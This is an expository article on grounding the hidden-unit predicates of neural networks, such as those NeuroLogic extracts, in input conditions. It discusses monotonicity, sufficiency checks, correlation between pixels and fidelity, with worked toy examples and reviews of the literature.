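# Using prior knowledge of pixels and measurements to explain hidden units in terms of inputs

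## Hidden predicates and what it means to ground them

A neural network turns an input, such as an image or a row of measurements, into an output by computing many intermediate numbers, which are the values of its hidden units. Researchers who want to explain a network in logical terms often replace each value with a yes-or-no statement, such as "this unit's value is at least 0.7", and describe the network's behaviour as rules over these statements. The rules are precise, but readers learn little from them because a hidden unit's value describes the inside of the network, not the input. Grounding a statement means finding a condition on the input that is true when the statement is true. This usually draws on knowledge from outside the network, called domain priors, such as that a higher pixel value means more ink, that pixels in certain places tend to be dark together, or that the petals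 of one species fall within a certain range of lengths. The central example here is NeuroLogic, a method that Geng and colleagues presented in January 2025. Its first version uses domain priors to explain one network that classifies handwritten digits and another that classifies iris flowers.

### From a hidden unit to a rule

Take a toy image of four pixels in a two-by-two square, each with a value between 0 (blank) and 1 (full ink). Call the top pixels x₁ and x₂ and the bottom pixels x₃ and x₄, from left to right. A hidden unit multiplies each pixel by a fixed number, its weight, adds up the products, adds one more fixed number, the bias, and passes the sum through an activation function. In many networks that function is ReLU (rectified linear unit), which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. With weights of +1 on the left, −1 on the right and a bias of −0.3, the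 unit computes

h = max(0, x₁ + x₃ − x₂ − x₄ − 0.3).

The result h is the unit's activation. An image with ink only in the left column gives 1.7, and an image with ink everywhere gives 0. Real networks have hundreds of such units in a layer, and the activations of one layer are the inputs to the next. Training sets the weights and biases.

A hidden predicate is the statement h ≥ t for some threshold t. Much depends on t, and NeuroLogic picks it separately for each class with a score that it calls purity:

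purity(t) = (share of the class's examples with h ≥ t) + (share of all other examples with h < t).

Suppose 40 of 100 images show a left-hand stroke. At t = 0.7, 36 of the 40 reach the threshold and 54 of the other 60 fall short, so purity is 0.9 + 0.9 = 1.8. At t = 0.2, all 40 reach it but only 30 of the other 60 fall short, so purity drops to 1 + 0.5 = 1.5. The score runs from 0 to 2, but the best threshold always scores at least 1 because a threshold that every image reaches scores 1 + 0. A purity of 1.1 therefore indicates almost no information.

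A single predicate with high purity can still be an unreliable sign of a class, because the score gives the class and all other images equal weight, whatever their numbers. With ten digits, the other images are about nine times as numerous. A predicate with purity 1.8 could be true of 90 out of 100 zeros and 90 out of 900 other digits, so half of the images that satisfy it would not be zeros.

So NeuroLogic combines predicates. It does not use every unit in the network: the first version starts from units that are characteristic of one class and keeps the units that contribute most to those. It then runs the training data through the network and records, for each example, which of the chosen predicates are true. Each recorded pattern is a conjunction, an "and" of predicates and negated predicates. The rule for a class is the disjunction, the "or", of the patterns that its examples produced.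 If left-stroke images produce only "P₁ and P₂ and P₃" and "P₁ and P₂ and not P₃", the two merge into

P₁ ∧ P₂ ⇒ left stroke.

How closely the rules match the network's accuracy varies. For ResNet50, a large image classifier, Geng and colleagues kept 15 predicates per class and collected an average of 236 patterns per class. The rules reached 71.27% accuracy, compared with the network's 76.13%. A later version of the method handles a Transformer with 66 million parameters that sorts tweets into four emotions. Between the first and last of its six layers, the average purity rises from about 1.1 to about 1.8, and the rules' accuracy rises from 38.92% to 80.58%, compared with 80.59% for the network. Five predicates were often enough. In the first two layers, adding more made the rules worse because the extra predicates were mostly noise.

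### Grounding a predicate in the first layer, and deeper

A first-layer predicate, one on a unit that receives the input directly, needs no approximation. For any positive t, max(0, z) ≥ t holds exactly when z ≥ t. (For t at zero or below, the predicate is true of every input and useless.) The statement h ≥ 0.7 in the toy network is therefore the same statement as

x₁ + x₃ − x₂ − x₄ ≥ 1.

One could say that the grounding is already finished. It is a condition on the input, and it is exactly right.

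The inequality is not readable, however. The digit images in MNIST, the standard collection that NeuroLogic uses, measure 28 by 28 pixels, so the corresponding inequality has 784 weights. A reader can test a given image against it by arithmetic but can't tell from the weights what the passing images look like, because a change in any pixel can be offset by changes in others. Even with four pixels, images that look very different satisfy the toy inequality. It holds for a single inked pixel at the top left, for two half-grey pixels on the left, and for three inked pixels provided that the blank one is on the right.

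A domain prior can shorten the list. Suppose that every image in the dataset contains exactly one full stroke, vertical or horizontal. The weighted sum is then 2 for a left stroke, −2 for a right stroke and 0 for either horizontal stroke, so the predicate means "there is a stroke on the left". This phrase explains the predicate far better than the inequality does, and it is always correct on this dataset. But much of its content came from the person who supplied the prior, and it can be wrong when the prior doesn't hold. For example, an image with ink everywhere has ink all down the left side, but the predicate is false.

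Deeper predicates do not even have the single inequality to start from. Add a second first-layer unit, k = max(0, x₁ + x₂ − x₃ − x₄ − 0.3), which is large when the top row has ink, and a unit in the next layer with activation max(0, h + k − 0.5). The predicate that this activation is at least 0.5 amounts to h + k ≥ 1. Because h and k can each be zero or positive, it unfolds into three alternatives:

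- x₁ + x₃ − x₂ − x₄ ≥ 1.3, or
- x₁ + x₂ − x₃ − x₄ ≥ 1.3, or
- x₁ − x₄ ≥ 0.8.

Two units in the lower layer produced three inequalities. In general, each combination of zero and positive units in that layer can have its own linear formula. Each layer in NeuroLogic's digit network has 256 units, which allow up to 2²⁵⁶ combinations, or roughly 10⁷⁷. An exact grounding still exists, but it would be too long to write down. For the tweet classifier, Geng and colleagues instead masked words in the input and noted which word in which position, such as "sad" at the end, switched a clause of the rule from true to false.

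Older methods dealt with depth by working backwards one layer at a time. According to *ERIC* (2020), attempts to extract rules from networks go back to at least the 1990s. A taxonomy from that decade by Andrews and colleagues, still in use, divides the methods into pedagogical ones, which treat the network as a black box, decompositional ones, which use its hidden units, and eclectic ones, which mix the two. DeepRED, a decompositional method from 2016, first learns rules that predict the class from the last hidden layer. It then replaces each term in those rules, such as "unit 4 is above 0.3", with rules about the layer below, and repeats this down to the input. The number of rules can grow quickly, since a rule with three terms that each need ten rules to replace them becomes a thousand rules. In *Efficient Decompositional Rule Extraction for Deep Neural Networks*, Espinosa Zarlenga, Shams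 and Jamnik (2021) describe the running time of DeepRED and its successor REM-D as exponential. Their own method, ECLAIRE, runs in polynomial time because it translates whole premises from each hidden layer straight into input conditions, independently of the other layers. In *CGXplain*, Hemker, Shams and Jamnik (2023) point out that a hidden layer rarely has a perfect description in terms of the input, so every substitution adds an error, which recursive substitution passes on. Trieu and Son (2026) still use the layered approach in *xDNN(ASP)* to turn small networks into logic programs. NeuroLogic instead builds its rules at one chosen layer and leaves grounding as a separate problem.

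### The forms an input condition can take

Three forms recur in this literature. *Checking extracted rules in Neural Networks* (Wurm, 2025) formally defines all three under slightly different names. The toy predicate x₁ + x₃ − x₂ − x₄ ≥ 1 can illustrate each.

An interval condition, or box, bounds each feature separately. An example is "x₁ and x₃ are at least 0.9, and x₂ and x₄ are at most 0.3". This box is easy to read, and whenever it holds, the weighted sum is at least 1.8 − 0.6 = 1.2, so the predicate is true. But the box excludes many images that also satisfy the predicate, such as the one whose only inked pixel is at the top left.

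A linear condition requires a weighted sum of features to reach a threshold. The toy predicate and every first-layer predicate with a positive threshold are linear conditions.

An M-of-N condition requires at least M of N listed statements to be true, such as "at least three of these four: x₁ ≥ 0.5, x₃ ≥ 0.5, x₂ < 0.5, x₄ < 0.5". If every pixel is either fully inked or blank, this condition is equivalent to the toy predicate, because the number of true statements is the weighted sum plus two. If greys are possible, the equivalence fails badly. With 0.5 in both left pixels and 0.49 in both right ones, all four statements are true but the weighted sum is only 0.02. Whether counting pixels describes the unit faithfully therefore depends on whether the images contain greys, not on the unit.

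Wurm shows that a box is a special case of a condition made of linear inequalities, which is itself a special case of M-of-N. The more general forms can express more but are usually harder to read.

A condition of any form is sufficient if it guarantees the predicate, or the network's prediction, whatever values the remaining features take. "x₁ and x₃ have full ink and x₂ is blank" is sufficient for the toy predicate because the sum is 2 − x₄, which cannot fall below 1. "x₁ and x₃ have full ink" is not sufficient, since ink in the right column can lower the sum to 0. It becomes sufficient under the prior that each image holds a single stroke, because that prior excludes the only counterexamples. Sufficiency therefore depends on whether the guarantee must cover all possible inputs or only the images someone expects to see.

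Checking sufficiency for a first-layer predicate takes one sum, which shows whether the inequality still holds when every free pixel takes its least favourable value. For a whole network, the check can be very hard. Wurm counts a rule as valid only if it holds for every real-valued input, and proves that deciding this for a ReLU network is co-NP-complete for all three forms. A counterexample is quick to confirm once found, but every known method that can always establish that none exists takes exponential time in the worst case.

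### Fidelity and accuracy

Since proofs take a lot of computation, most work on rule extraction measures agreement on a sample. Fidelity is the share of examples on which the explanation gives the same output as the network, while accuracy is the share on which it gives the true label. One can also compute fidelity for a single predicate, as the share of inputs on which the hidden predicate and its proposed grounding are both true or both false.

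Fidelity and accuracy differ whenever the network makes mistakes, because a faithful explanation has to reproduce them. The full rule list in *NN2Rules* (2022) decomposes the network completely, so it has 100% fidelity and exactly the same test accuracy as the network. On FICO, a credit-risk dataset, Hemker and colleagues' rules had very high fidelity but fairly low accuracy, because they closely matched a network that was itself poor at the task.

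Conversely, matching accuracy is weak evidence of fidelity. The tweet rules (80.58% accurate) and their network (80.59%) could in principle err on entirely different tweets, and would then disagree on almost 39% of all the tweets. That is unlikely when the rules consist of the network's own units, but the accuracy figures don't rule it out.

A rule set with high fidelity to a network can still rely on different inputs, which matters a good deal for images. If two pixels always have the same value in the data, a rule about one of them agrees perfectly with a network that uses only the other. Hemker and colleagues point out more generally that when features are not independent, a rule set is not guaranteed to rely on the same variables as the network. They therefore compare the feature importance rankings of the rule set and the network as well as their outputs.

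### Whether single units are worth explaining

All of this assumes that it makes sense to describe a single hidden unit. For some years the prevailing view was that it does not. Anthropic (2023) wrote that the neuron (the usual name for a hidden unit in this debate) is not a natural unit for human understanding, because many neurons respond to several seemingly unrelated things. For example, one neuron in the image model Inception v1 fires for both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Much of the field turned to sparse autoencoders, which are second networks trained to re-express the activations as a larger set of cleaner features.

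Recent evidence is more favorable to neurons. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that neurons are as sparse a set of features as those from sparse autoencoders. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (Cammarata, October 2026) estimates that roughly 90% of "neuron poles" in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main job, where a pole is the positive or negative side of a neuron's activation. Cammarata warns that this figure depends on the threshold for counting weak activations and on what counts as "one thing". A companion study of a related model, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), found that removing the weakest 92.2% of activations in the model's expert layers raised its loss, the measure of its prediction error, by only 2.9%. This gives some reason to focus on strong activations, as a hidden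 predicate with a high threshold does.

A unit with a single function may still be hard to ground. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) looked at what a neuron contributes to the output as well as what makes it fire, and found two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. One of their neurons adds the word "John" when the prompt concerns John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and also when it concerns John the Evangelist. This effect is easy to name, but it is hard to state a condition on the input that covers both prompts, and an automated description of when the neuron fires never mentions John.

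*LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons each of 23 open models must keep per word fragment to hold the rise in loss to 2.9%. In the Gemma 3 family, the count grows from about 14,000 in the smallest model to about 286,000 in the largest. Fifteen predicates per class is very selective by comparison, but a digit classifier with four layers of 256 units is a much smaller network, and none of these studies examined one.

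## Pixel monotonicity: what follows from "higher values mean more ink"

To ground the predicates of their digit network, Geng, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Decoding Interpretable Logic Rules from Neural Networks*, start from a prior about pixels: "Higher values indicate greater pixel activation". In MNIST that means more ink. This seems too obvious to discuss, but it is easy to slide from it to stronger claims about how units and digits respond to ink. Four claims need separating:

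- **Encoding:** a larger number in the file stands for more ink.
- **Fixed direction:** as any one pixel rises, a unit's activation either never falls or never rises, whatever the other pixels are.
- **Rising unit:** a unit's activation never falls when someone adds ink, wherever the ink goes.
- **Stable class:** a digit keeps its class when someone adds ink.

A function is monotone in an input if it changes in only one direction, or not at all, as that input rises. The last three claims are about monotonicity, but the prior itself covers only the encoding, in which higher pixel values mean more ink.

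### Testing the four claims

Whether high values mean ink depends on the file format. MNIST stores ink as high values and blank paper as zero, so its digits appear white on black. An ordinary scan stores ink as low values and paper as high ones. If the toy network had learned from such scans, every pixel value v would have been 1 − v, and the predicate for a left-hand stroke, x₁ + x₃ − x₂ − x₄ ≥ 1, would have been x₂ + x₄ − x₁ − x₃ ≥ 1. Someone who still assumed that high values mean ink would misread it as a stroke on the right.

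The fixed-direction claim holds for every unit in the first layer. If pixel i increases by d and the other pixels stay the same, the weighted sum changes by wᵢ × d. The sum therefore rises if the weight wᵢ is positive, falls if it is negative and stays the same if it is zero. ReLU never reverses the order of two numbers, so the activation moves in the same direction as the sum or does not change. This argument requires no data or assumptions about images.

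A deeper unit may not have a fixed direction for every pixel. The toy network's deeper unit computes max(0, h + k − 0.5), where h responds to ink on the left and k to ink at the top. Ink at the bottom left, x₃, raises h but lowers k. Suppose x₁ and x₂ are 0.5, x₄ is 0, and x₃ goes from 0 to 0.5 to 1. h goes from 0 to 0.2 to 0.7, while k goes from 0.7 to 0.2 to 0. The deeper unit therefore starts at 0.2, drops to 0 and returns to 0.2. NeuroLogic's digit predicates are all on the first hidden layer, so each has a fixed direction for every pixel. Its ResNet50 predicates are just before the output, where a fixed direction isn't guaranteed.

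The claim that a unit's activation rises with added ink does not hold for units with negative weights. In the toy network, adding a full right column to a left-hand stroke lowers h to 0. But a unit without negative weights would be a poor digit detector, because if it reached its threshold on some 1, it would also reach it on every image with the same ink and more, including any 4 whose upright covers that 1.

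The stable-class claim is about digits rather than networks, and it is false. Closing the gaps on the left side of a 3 turns it into an 8. If the claim were true, a completely inked image would have to be both a 0 and a 1, because adding enough ink to either digit produces that image.

We can at least say that, for a first-layer predicate, ink at pixels with positive weights counts towards it and ink at pixels with negative weights counts against it. We get the direction from the signs of the weights, and we can describe the input as "ink" because we already know that higher pixel values mean more ink.

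### The worst-value check

Each input moves a unit's weighted sum in a fixed direction, so a single sum can show whether part of an input is sufficient for a first-layer predicate. For example, with inputs between 0 and 1, the input (1, 1, 0) satisfies the predicate 3x₁ + 2x₂ − x₃ ≥ 2 with a sum of 5. A subset of these three values guarantees the predicate exactly when the sum is still at least 2 with every other input at its worst value, which is 0 where the weight is positive and 1 where it is negative.

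| Values kept | Worst values of the rest | Sum | Sufficient? |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ = 1 | x₂ = 0, x₃ = 1 | 2 | Yes |
| x₂ = 1 | x₁ = 0, x₃ = 1 | 1 | No |
| x₃ = 0 | x₁ = 0, x₂ = 0 | 0 | No |
| x₂ = 1, x₃ = 0 | x₁ = 0 | 2 | Yes |

Full ink in x₁ is therefore sufficient by itself, whereas full ink in x₂ is sufficient only if x₃ is blank.

The check works because no other values of the free inputs could give a lower sum. For an MNIST image with 700 free pixels, trying every combination of blank and full ink would take 2⁷⁰⁰ evaluations and still omit the grey values. The check requires a fixed direction for each pixel and a known range, here 0 to 1. The directions need not all be upward, and the check works equally well if the numbers represent something other than ink.

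Without a fixed direction, the worst value can lie anywhere in the range. The toy network's deeper unit had an activation of 0.2 at both x₃ = 0 and x₃ = 1, but 0 at x₃ = 0.5. Someone who tried only the two ends would wrongly conclude that the activation is always at least 0.1.

Finding the smallest sufficient set of pixels is also easy for a single first-layer predicate. On the input (1, 1, 0), the weighted sum exceeds the threshold by 5 − 2 = 3. Freeing x₁ could use up 3 of this margin, freeing x₂ could use up 2, and freeing x₃ could use up 1. We free the inputs that could use up the least margin first, and stop before the total exceeds 3. This frees x₃ and x₂, which together could use up exactly 3, so only x₁ has to keep its value.

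Rule extractors have long used weight signs. As Geng and colleagues describe it, Fu's 1991 KT algorithm divides a unit's inputs into positive and negative ones. It searches for combinations of positive inputs that make the unit's statement true, then for negative inputs that the rule can leave out without making the statement false.

### Explaining a whole monotone classifier

Marques-Silva, Gerspacher and colleagues (2021), in *Explanations for Monotonic Classifiers*, extend the same idea from one unit to a complete classifier. Their algorithm only has to run the classifier, so it doesn't matter what is inside. It does require that each feature have a lowest and a highest value, that the classes have an order, and that raising a feature never lower the class. (If a feature works the other way, one can reverse its sign first.)

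Their example is a formula for student grades, with marks from 0 to 10. The final score is 0.3 × quiz + 0.6 × exam + 0.1 × homework, or the mark for an optional project if that is higher. A score of at least 9 earns an A, 7 a B, 5 a C, 4 a D and 2 an E. One student has 10 for both the quiz and the exam, 5 for homework and no project, which gives a score of 9.5 and an A. The question is which of these marks guarantee the A.

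The algorithm keeps two copies of the student's marks and frees one feature at a time, setting it to its lowest value in one copy and its highest in the other. If the classifier still gives both copies the same class, it also gives that class to every student whose marks lie between them, so the feature can stay free. Otherwise, the algorithm restores the feature's original value in both copies.

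With the quiz free, the lower copy scores 6.5, a C, and with the exam free it scores 3.5, an E, so both marks have to stay in the explanation. With homework free, the lower copy scores exactly 9, which is still an A, and freeing the project mark can only raise the score. The explanation is therefore that 10 in the quiz and 10 in the exam guarantee an A. Two copies are necessary because a middle grade could change in either direction. A hidden predicate that is true can only change to false, so it needs only the copy with the worst values.

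The algorithm runs the classifier twice per feature, so it is fast as long as a single prediction is fast, a condition that *Logic-Based Explainability in Machine Learning* (2022) states explicitly. For models with yes-or-no inputs, *On Computing Probabilistic Explanations for Decision Trees* (2022) traces the basic result to work by Goldsmith and colleagues in 2005. The paper also extends the result to weaker guarantees that hold with a chosen probability, for models where one can efficiently count how many ways of filling in the free inputs lead to a yes.

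The resulting explanation is minimal, meaning that dropping any feature from it would destroy the guarantee. An input can have several minimal explanations of different lengths. In the three-input example, "x₁ is full" and "x₂ is full and x₃ is blank" are both minimal. The algorithm finds the longer one if it tries to free x₁ first, and the shorter one if it starts with x₂ or x₃. Listing them all is hard in general. Marques-Silva and colleagues prove that it is NP-complete even to decide whether a classifier with N features has more than N/2 minimal explanations for an input. A proposed solution to an NP-complete problem is quick to check, but nobody knows a method that always finds one quickly.

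They also compared their tool with Anchor, a heuristic explainer that tests variations of an input. On a bankruptcy-risk dataset, their tool ran the classifier 24 times on average and Anchor ran it 1,217 times. The explanations were about equally short, at 2.0 and 2.18 features. In 64.1% of cases, however, some possible input matched Anchor's explanation but got a different class. On a diabetes dataset the share was 18.8%. These inputs can be combinations of values that never occur in practice, so an Anchor explanation that fails on them could still be right about every real company.

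### Smallest explanations of monotone networks

A reader would usually want the shortest explanation, not just one from which no feature can be removed. El Harzli, Cuenca Grau and Horrocks (2022), in *Cardinality-Minimal Explanations for Monotonic Neural Networks*, prove that deciding whether some set of at most k features is sufficient is NP-complete for monotone networks whose units jump from 0 to 1 at a threshold. Monotonicity still helps, because the same question for general ReLU networks belongs to a class that researchers believe is harder.

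*Explain Yourself, Briefly! Self-Explaining Neural Networks with Concise Sufficient Reasons* (2025) shows that the problem is NP-complete for neural networks in general if each free feature takes one fixed baseline value instead of every possible value. In a monotone model, the free features' worst values act as such a baseline, which is why monotonicity makes the problem easier.

El Harzli and colleagues also present a greedy algorithm and wrongly claim that it always finds a smallest explanation in polynomial time if the units are continuous, as ReLU units are. The algorithm sets all features to their worst values, restores each one separately, and ranks the features by how much the output rises. It then restores them cumulatively in that order until the original prediction returns.

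One counterexample is a network that computes 3 × max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1) + max(0, x₃), with a threshold of 2.5 and the input (1, 1, 1). Restoring x₃ alone raises the output from 0 to 1, while restoring x₁ or x₂ alone has no effect. The algorithm therefore starts with x₃ and ends with all three features. But x₁ and x₂ are sufficient without x₃, because together they give 3. The proof treats the relative influence of two features as constant, but that influence can change from one input to another.

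The claim is unlikely to hold even with a better algorithm, because the problem is NP-hard for monotone ReLU networks too. Suppose each input stands for a person, and the network has one hidden unit max(0, xᵤ + xᵥ − 1) for every pair of people u and v who know each other. The output is the sum of these units, every input starts at 1, and the threshold is k(k − 1)/2. When the free inputs are set to 0, a pair contributes 1 if both its inputs are kept and 0 otherwise. A set of k inputs is therefore sufficient exactly when those k people all know one another. Deciding whether such a group exists is the clique problem, which is NP-complete.

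The greedy algorithm returns sufficient sets, but not always the smallest ones. On a loan dataset with 28 features, the sets contained 27.6 features on average, while changing a prediction required changing only 1.8 features on average. Some of the sets may be larger than necessary, but the result suggests that a guarantee covering every possible value of the free features may leave very few of them free. An explanation of a digit that fixed nearly all 784 pixels would be correct, but it wouldn't help anyone understand the prediction.

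### What the all-white image hides

Another common way to study a unit is to look for the input that activates it most. In MNIST, where ink is white, an all-white image maximises every unit whose activation rises with every pixel's value. This is true even if one unit depends almost entirely on the top left corner and another on the centre, so the maximising image doesn't show which pixels matter to a unit.

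Units with negative weights have more distinctive best inputs, but the problem remains. The best input for a first-layer unit has full ink wherever the weight is positive and none wherever it is negative, so it reveals the signs of the weights but not their sizes. A unit with weights 3, 2 and −1 reaches its maximum of 5 at (1, 1, 0), and so does a unit with weights 1, 4 and −1. The worst-value check distinguishes them. If the threshold is 2, full ink in x₁ is sufficient for the first unit but not the second, and full ink in x₂ is sufficient for the second but not the first.

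Limiting the amount of ink also helps. If an image can contain only one pixel's worth of ink, the best place for it is x₁ when the weights are 3, 2 and −1, and x₂ when they are 1, 4 and −1. However, the explainer chooses this limit. There is also a theorem that places broader restrictions on feature visualization, the usual name for this search for best inputs.

### Assuming monotonicity or building it in

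Assuming the wrong direction produces false guarantees. Someone who believed that more ink never makes the toy predicate false would take a blank right column as the worst case and wrongly conclude that a full left column is sufficient. In the first layer, inspecting the weights exposes this mistake. For a deep ReLU network, checking monotonicity is co-NP-complete, according to *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (2026). This difficulty is one reason to build monotonicity into the network instead.

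Ordinary training doesn't reliably produce monotonicity. In *Counterexample-Guided Learning of Monotonic Neural Networks*, Sivaraman, Millstein and colleagues (2020) trained networks on tasks where the direction of a feature's effect is common knowledge. For instance, a car's fuel economy should fall as its weight, engine displacement and horsepower rise. For up to half of the cars, changing only one of these features could move the prediction the wrong way. The highest share on any of their datasets was 98%.

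They proposed two remedies, the first of which corrects the network's output at prediction time. If the network values a three-room house above an otherwise identical house with four rooms, the corrected version can raise the price of the larger house to match. For each prediction, a solver looks for the largest such counterexample. This guarantees monotonicity and hardly affected accuracy: the mean squared error on the car data was 9.33 before the correction and between 9.19 and 9.63 after it, depending on which features they constrained. The second remedy adds the counterexamples to the training data, which does not guarantee monotonicity by itself. On average, it removed 62% of the counterexamples on test data, and it reduced the error on a house-price dataset from 14.37 to as little as 11.66.

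Correcting the output does not change hidden predicates, because it leaves the hidden units as they were. It can also be slow. When Marques-Silva and colleagues explained a corrected network's predictions on the car data, each run took 105.9 seconds on average, almost all of it spent running the classifier.

Networks that are monotone by construction do constrain the hidden units. The simplest way to build one is to allow no negative weights in any layer, so that no unit's value falls when an input rises. Sartor, Sinigaglia and Susto (2025) explain in *Advancing Constrained Monotonic Neural Networks* that this works badly with ReLU because the network can then represent only convex functions, which never become less steep as an input rises. It could not learn, for example, that extra ink stops mattering once a stroke is dark enough.

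The opposite restriction, allowing no positive weights, removes the problem. Sartor and colleagues prove that a four-layer ReLU network with this restriction can approximate any monotone function. Each layer reverses the direction of the inputs' effect, so the output rises with the inputs if the number of layers is even. The reversals also let the network level off at high values, whereas ReLU alone levels off only at low ones. Every hidden unit, at any depth, responds to each input in a fixed direction, so the worst-value check works in any layer and takes one run of the network up to that layer.

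For practical training, they use a layer that accepts weights of both signs, where the sign determines the side on which a unit levels off. It matched or beat every other method in their comparison on five datasets. Its clearest lead was on heart disease, with 94% accuracy compared with 90% for the next best method. *Monotonic Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks* (2026) replaces single weights with learned curves. This design performs about as well as the leading methods, but trails one of them by 1.4 percentage points on a chest X-ray task when the whole network is trainable.

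These benchmarks treat only some features as monotone: 5 of 28 in the loan data and 8 of 280 in a blog-comment dataset. When El Harzli and colleagues required all 28 loan features to be monotone, their network reached 60% accuracy, compared with 65.4% for Sartor and colleagues' network. Forcing a direction on features that have none could well explain part of the gap, though the two set-ups also differ in other ways. In lending, there are good reasons to expect certain directions. For example, a higher salary should not reduce the loan a bank offers. Decision-tree models with such constraints are the de facto standard in credit modelling, according to *Learned Monotone Recurrent Features in Governed Credit Scoring* (2026).

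There are no such reasons to expect monotonicity in pixels. If a network's score for "3" could never fall as ink increased, adding ink to turn a 3 into an 8 could not lower it. Sivaraman and colleagues warn that their tools allow people to impose monotonicity on features that should not have it, and this includes the pixels of a digit.

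## Spatial correlation: what related pixels reveal and what they hide

The second prior that Geng and colleagues apply to their digit network is "Pixels in certain locations tend to be strongly correlated". Two pixels are correlated if the darkness of one helps to predict the darkness of the other across the dataset. In MNIST, neighbouring pixels usually darken together because a pen stroke is more than one pixel wide.

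This is a claim about images. It does not imply that a hidden unit has a local receptive field, meaning that it reads only a small patch of the image, or that its weights change gradually from one pixel to the next. Those are claims about the network. Even two of the three together don't guarantee the third:

| Case | Neighbouring pixels covary | Unit reads a small patch | Weights are smooth |
|---|---|---|---|
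| Equal weights on all 784 pixels, digit images | Yes | No | Yes |
| Alternating +1 and −1 on a 3-by-3 patch, digit images | Yes | Yes | No |
| A small spot of weights that fade out from its centre, images of pure static | No | Yes | Yes |

A smooth picture of what a unit responds to isn't evidence of smooth weights either, because people who search for the input that most activates a unit often penalize roughness.

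Similar mismatches arise in training. Ingrosso and Goldt (2022), in *Data-driven emergence of convolutional structure in neural networks*, trained a network with 100 hidden units, each connected to every pixel, to distinguish two kinds of artificial texture, one of which varied more rapidly across the image. About half of the units became local, with large weights in only one small region, and the rest had weights that oscillated across the image. When they replaced the textures with blurrier ones that had the same covariances between pixels but no sharp edges, the network did almost as well, but none of its units became local. Covariance between pixels therefore doesn't determine whether units become local.

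To measure locality, they used the inverse participation ratio, Σwᵢ⁴ / (Σwᵢ²)². It equals 1 if a unit has a single non-zero weight and 1/784 if it weights all the pixels of a 28-by-28 image equally. *Nonlinear dynamics of localization in neural receptive fields* (Lufkin, Saxe and Grant, 2025) traced the effect to the distribution of single pixel values. Values concentrated at two extremes favour local units most strongly, while bell-shaped (Gaussian) values do not produce them. Both studies assume that image statistics are the same at every position. This isn't true of MNIST, where the digits are centred, so we can't use these results to predict which kind of unit a digit network will learn.

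### Shuffling the pixels

Applying the same random rearrangement of the 784 pixel positions to every MNIST image makes the digits unreadable to people, but a fully connected network, in which every first-layer unit has a weight for every pixel, can learn them just as well.

The reason is that a weighted sum doesn't depend on the order of its terms. If we rearrange a unit's weights in the same way as the pixels, its activation stays the same. Training preserves this match. The starting weights are independent draws from one distribution, so the rearranged start is as likely as the original, and each update to a weight depends on the values of its pixel but not on the pixel's position. *Why Are Convolutional Nets More Sample-Efficient than Fully-Connected Nets?* (2020) calls this property permutation invariance and notes that it also holds for Adam and AdaGrad, two common training methods that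 adjust the step size for each weight.

A convolutional network, the standard design for images, does have a built-in notion of neighbouring pixels, because it slides small filters across the image. Ivan (2019), in *Convolutional Neural Networks on Randomized Data*, trained both kinds of network on original and shuffled images of digits (MNIST), clothes (Fashion-MNIST) and photographed objects (CIFAR-10). The test accuracies were:

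| Images | Fully connected, original | Fully connected, shuffled | Convolutional, original | Convolutional, shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 98.7% | 98.6% | 99.5% | 98.2% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 91.0% | 90.9% | 94.3% | 89.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | 59.3% | 59.3% | 88.9% | 57.3% |

Shuffling preserves the correlations between pixels but moves former neighbours far apart. When Ivan spread the convolutional filters over a wider area, accuracy on shuffled CIFAR-10 rose to 62%.

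The prior about "certain locations" is therefore as true of shuffled digits as of ordinary ones. A network trained on shuffled digits could have predicates of the same purity and rules of the same accuracy, but its weights would look random until someone put the pixels back in order. If a fully connected network's weights form continuous strokes, the continuity comes from the training images, and we can see it only because we know which pixels are neighbours.

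### Fewer pixels, or regions

For someone who wants a short grounding, correlation is useful because one pixel can stand for a group. Take the toy predicate x₁ + x₃ − x₂ − x₄ ≥ 1 and a dataset of vertical strokes of varying darkness, in which the two pixels of a column always have the same value. We can then replace x₃ with x₁ and x₄ with x₂, which leaves

x₁ − x₂ ≥ 0.5.

The short condition agrees with the predicate on every input in the dataset, but not on every possible input. For example, if x₁ is 0.6 and the other pixels are blank, the condition is true but the predicate is false.

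Real correlations are imperfect, so replacing one pixel with another introduces an error, even when the two are strongly correlated. If two pixels have the same variance and a correlation of 0.95, the standard deviation of their difference is √(2 × 0.05), or 32%, of the standard deviation of either pixel. When hundreds of pixels are replaced this way, these errors can add up.

The alternative is to describe regions. If L is the average of the left column and R the average of the right, the toy predicate is L − R ≥ 0.5 for every possible image, because the weights within each column are equal. Dividing an MNIST image into 4-by-4 blocks would give 49 regions instead of 784 pixels. Where the weights within a block differ, using the average is exact only if the pixels in the block always have the same value as each other. The worst case is a block in which large positive and negative weights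 cancel out. The block then appears to have no effect on the unit, even though small differences between its pixels do affect it.

### Large weights on irrelevant pixels

Opposite weights on correlated pixels also mislead people who read the weights as a picture. Suppose x₁ is a pixel where a stroke may appear, x₂ is a pixel in the margin, and uneven lighting in the scanner affects both equally. If s is the ink from the stroke and d is the effect of the lighting, both measured relative to their averages, then

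x₁ = s + d and x₂ = d.

A unit with weights (1, −1) computes x₁ − x₂ = s, which is the ink. The pixel x₂ contains no information about the stroke, and the unit uses it only to subtract the lighting from x₁. Statisticians call such an input a suppressor. Displaying the weights as an image can be misleading, because they seem to describe a shape with ink at x₁ and none at x₂.

Covariance, which measures how far two quantities vary together, reveals the difference. Let s and d be independent, each with variance 1. Then x₁ has variance 2, x₂ has variance 1, and their covariance is 1. Multiplying the covariances by the weights gives

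- for x₁: 2 × 1 + 1 × (−1) = 1
- for x₂: 1 × 1 + 1 × (−1) = 0.

These are the covariances between each pixel and the unit's output. The second pixel has as large a weight as the first but no association with the signal.

Training is likely to produce such weights because half the variance of x₁ is noise and x₂ removes all of it. *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen, 2025) gives the example of a model that detects epilepsy from activity in one brain region and uses a second, unaffected region to cancel noise. An explanation that highlights both regions could lead a doctor to suspect the unaffected one.

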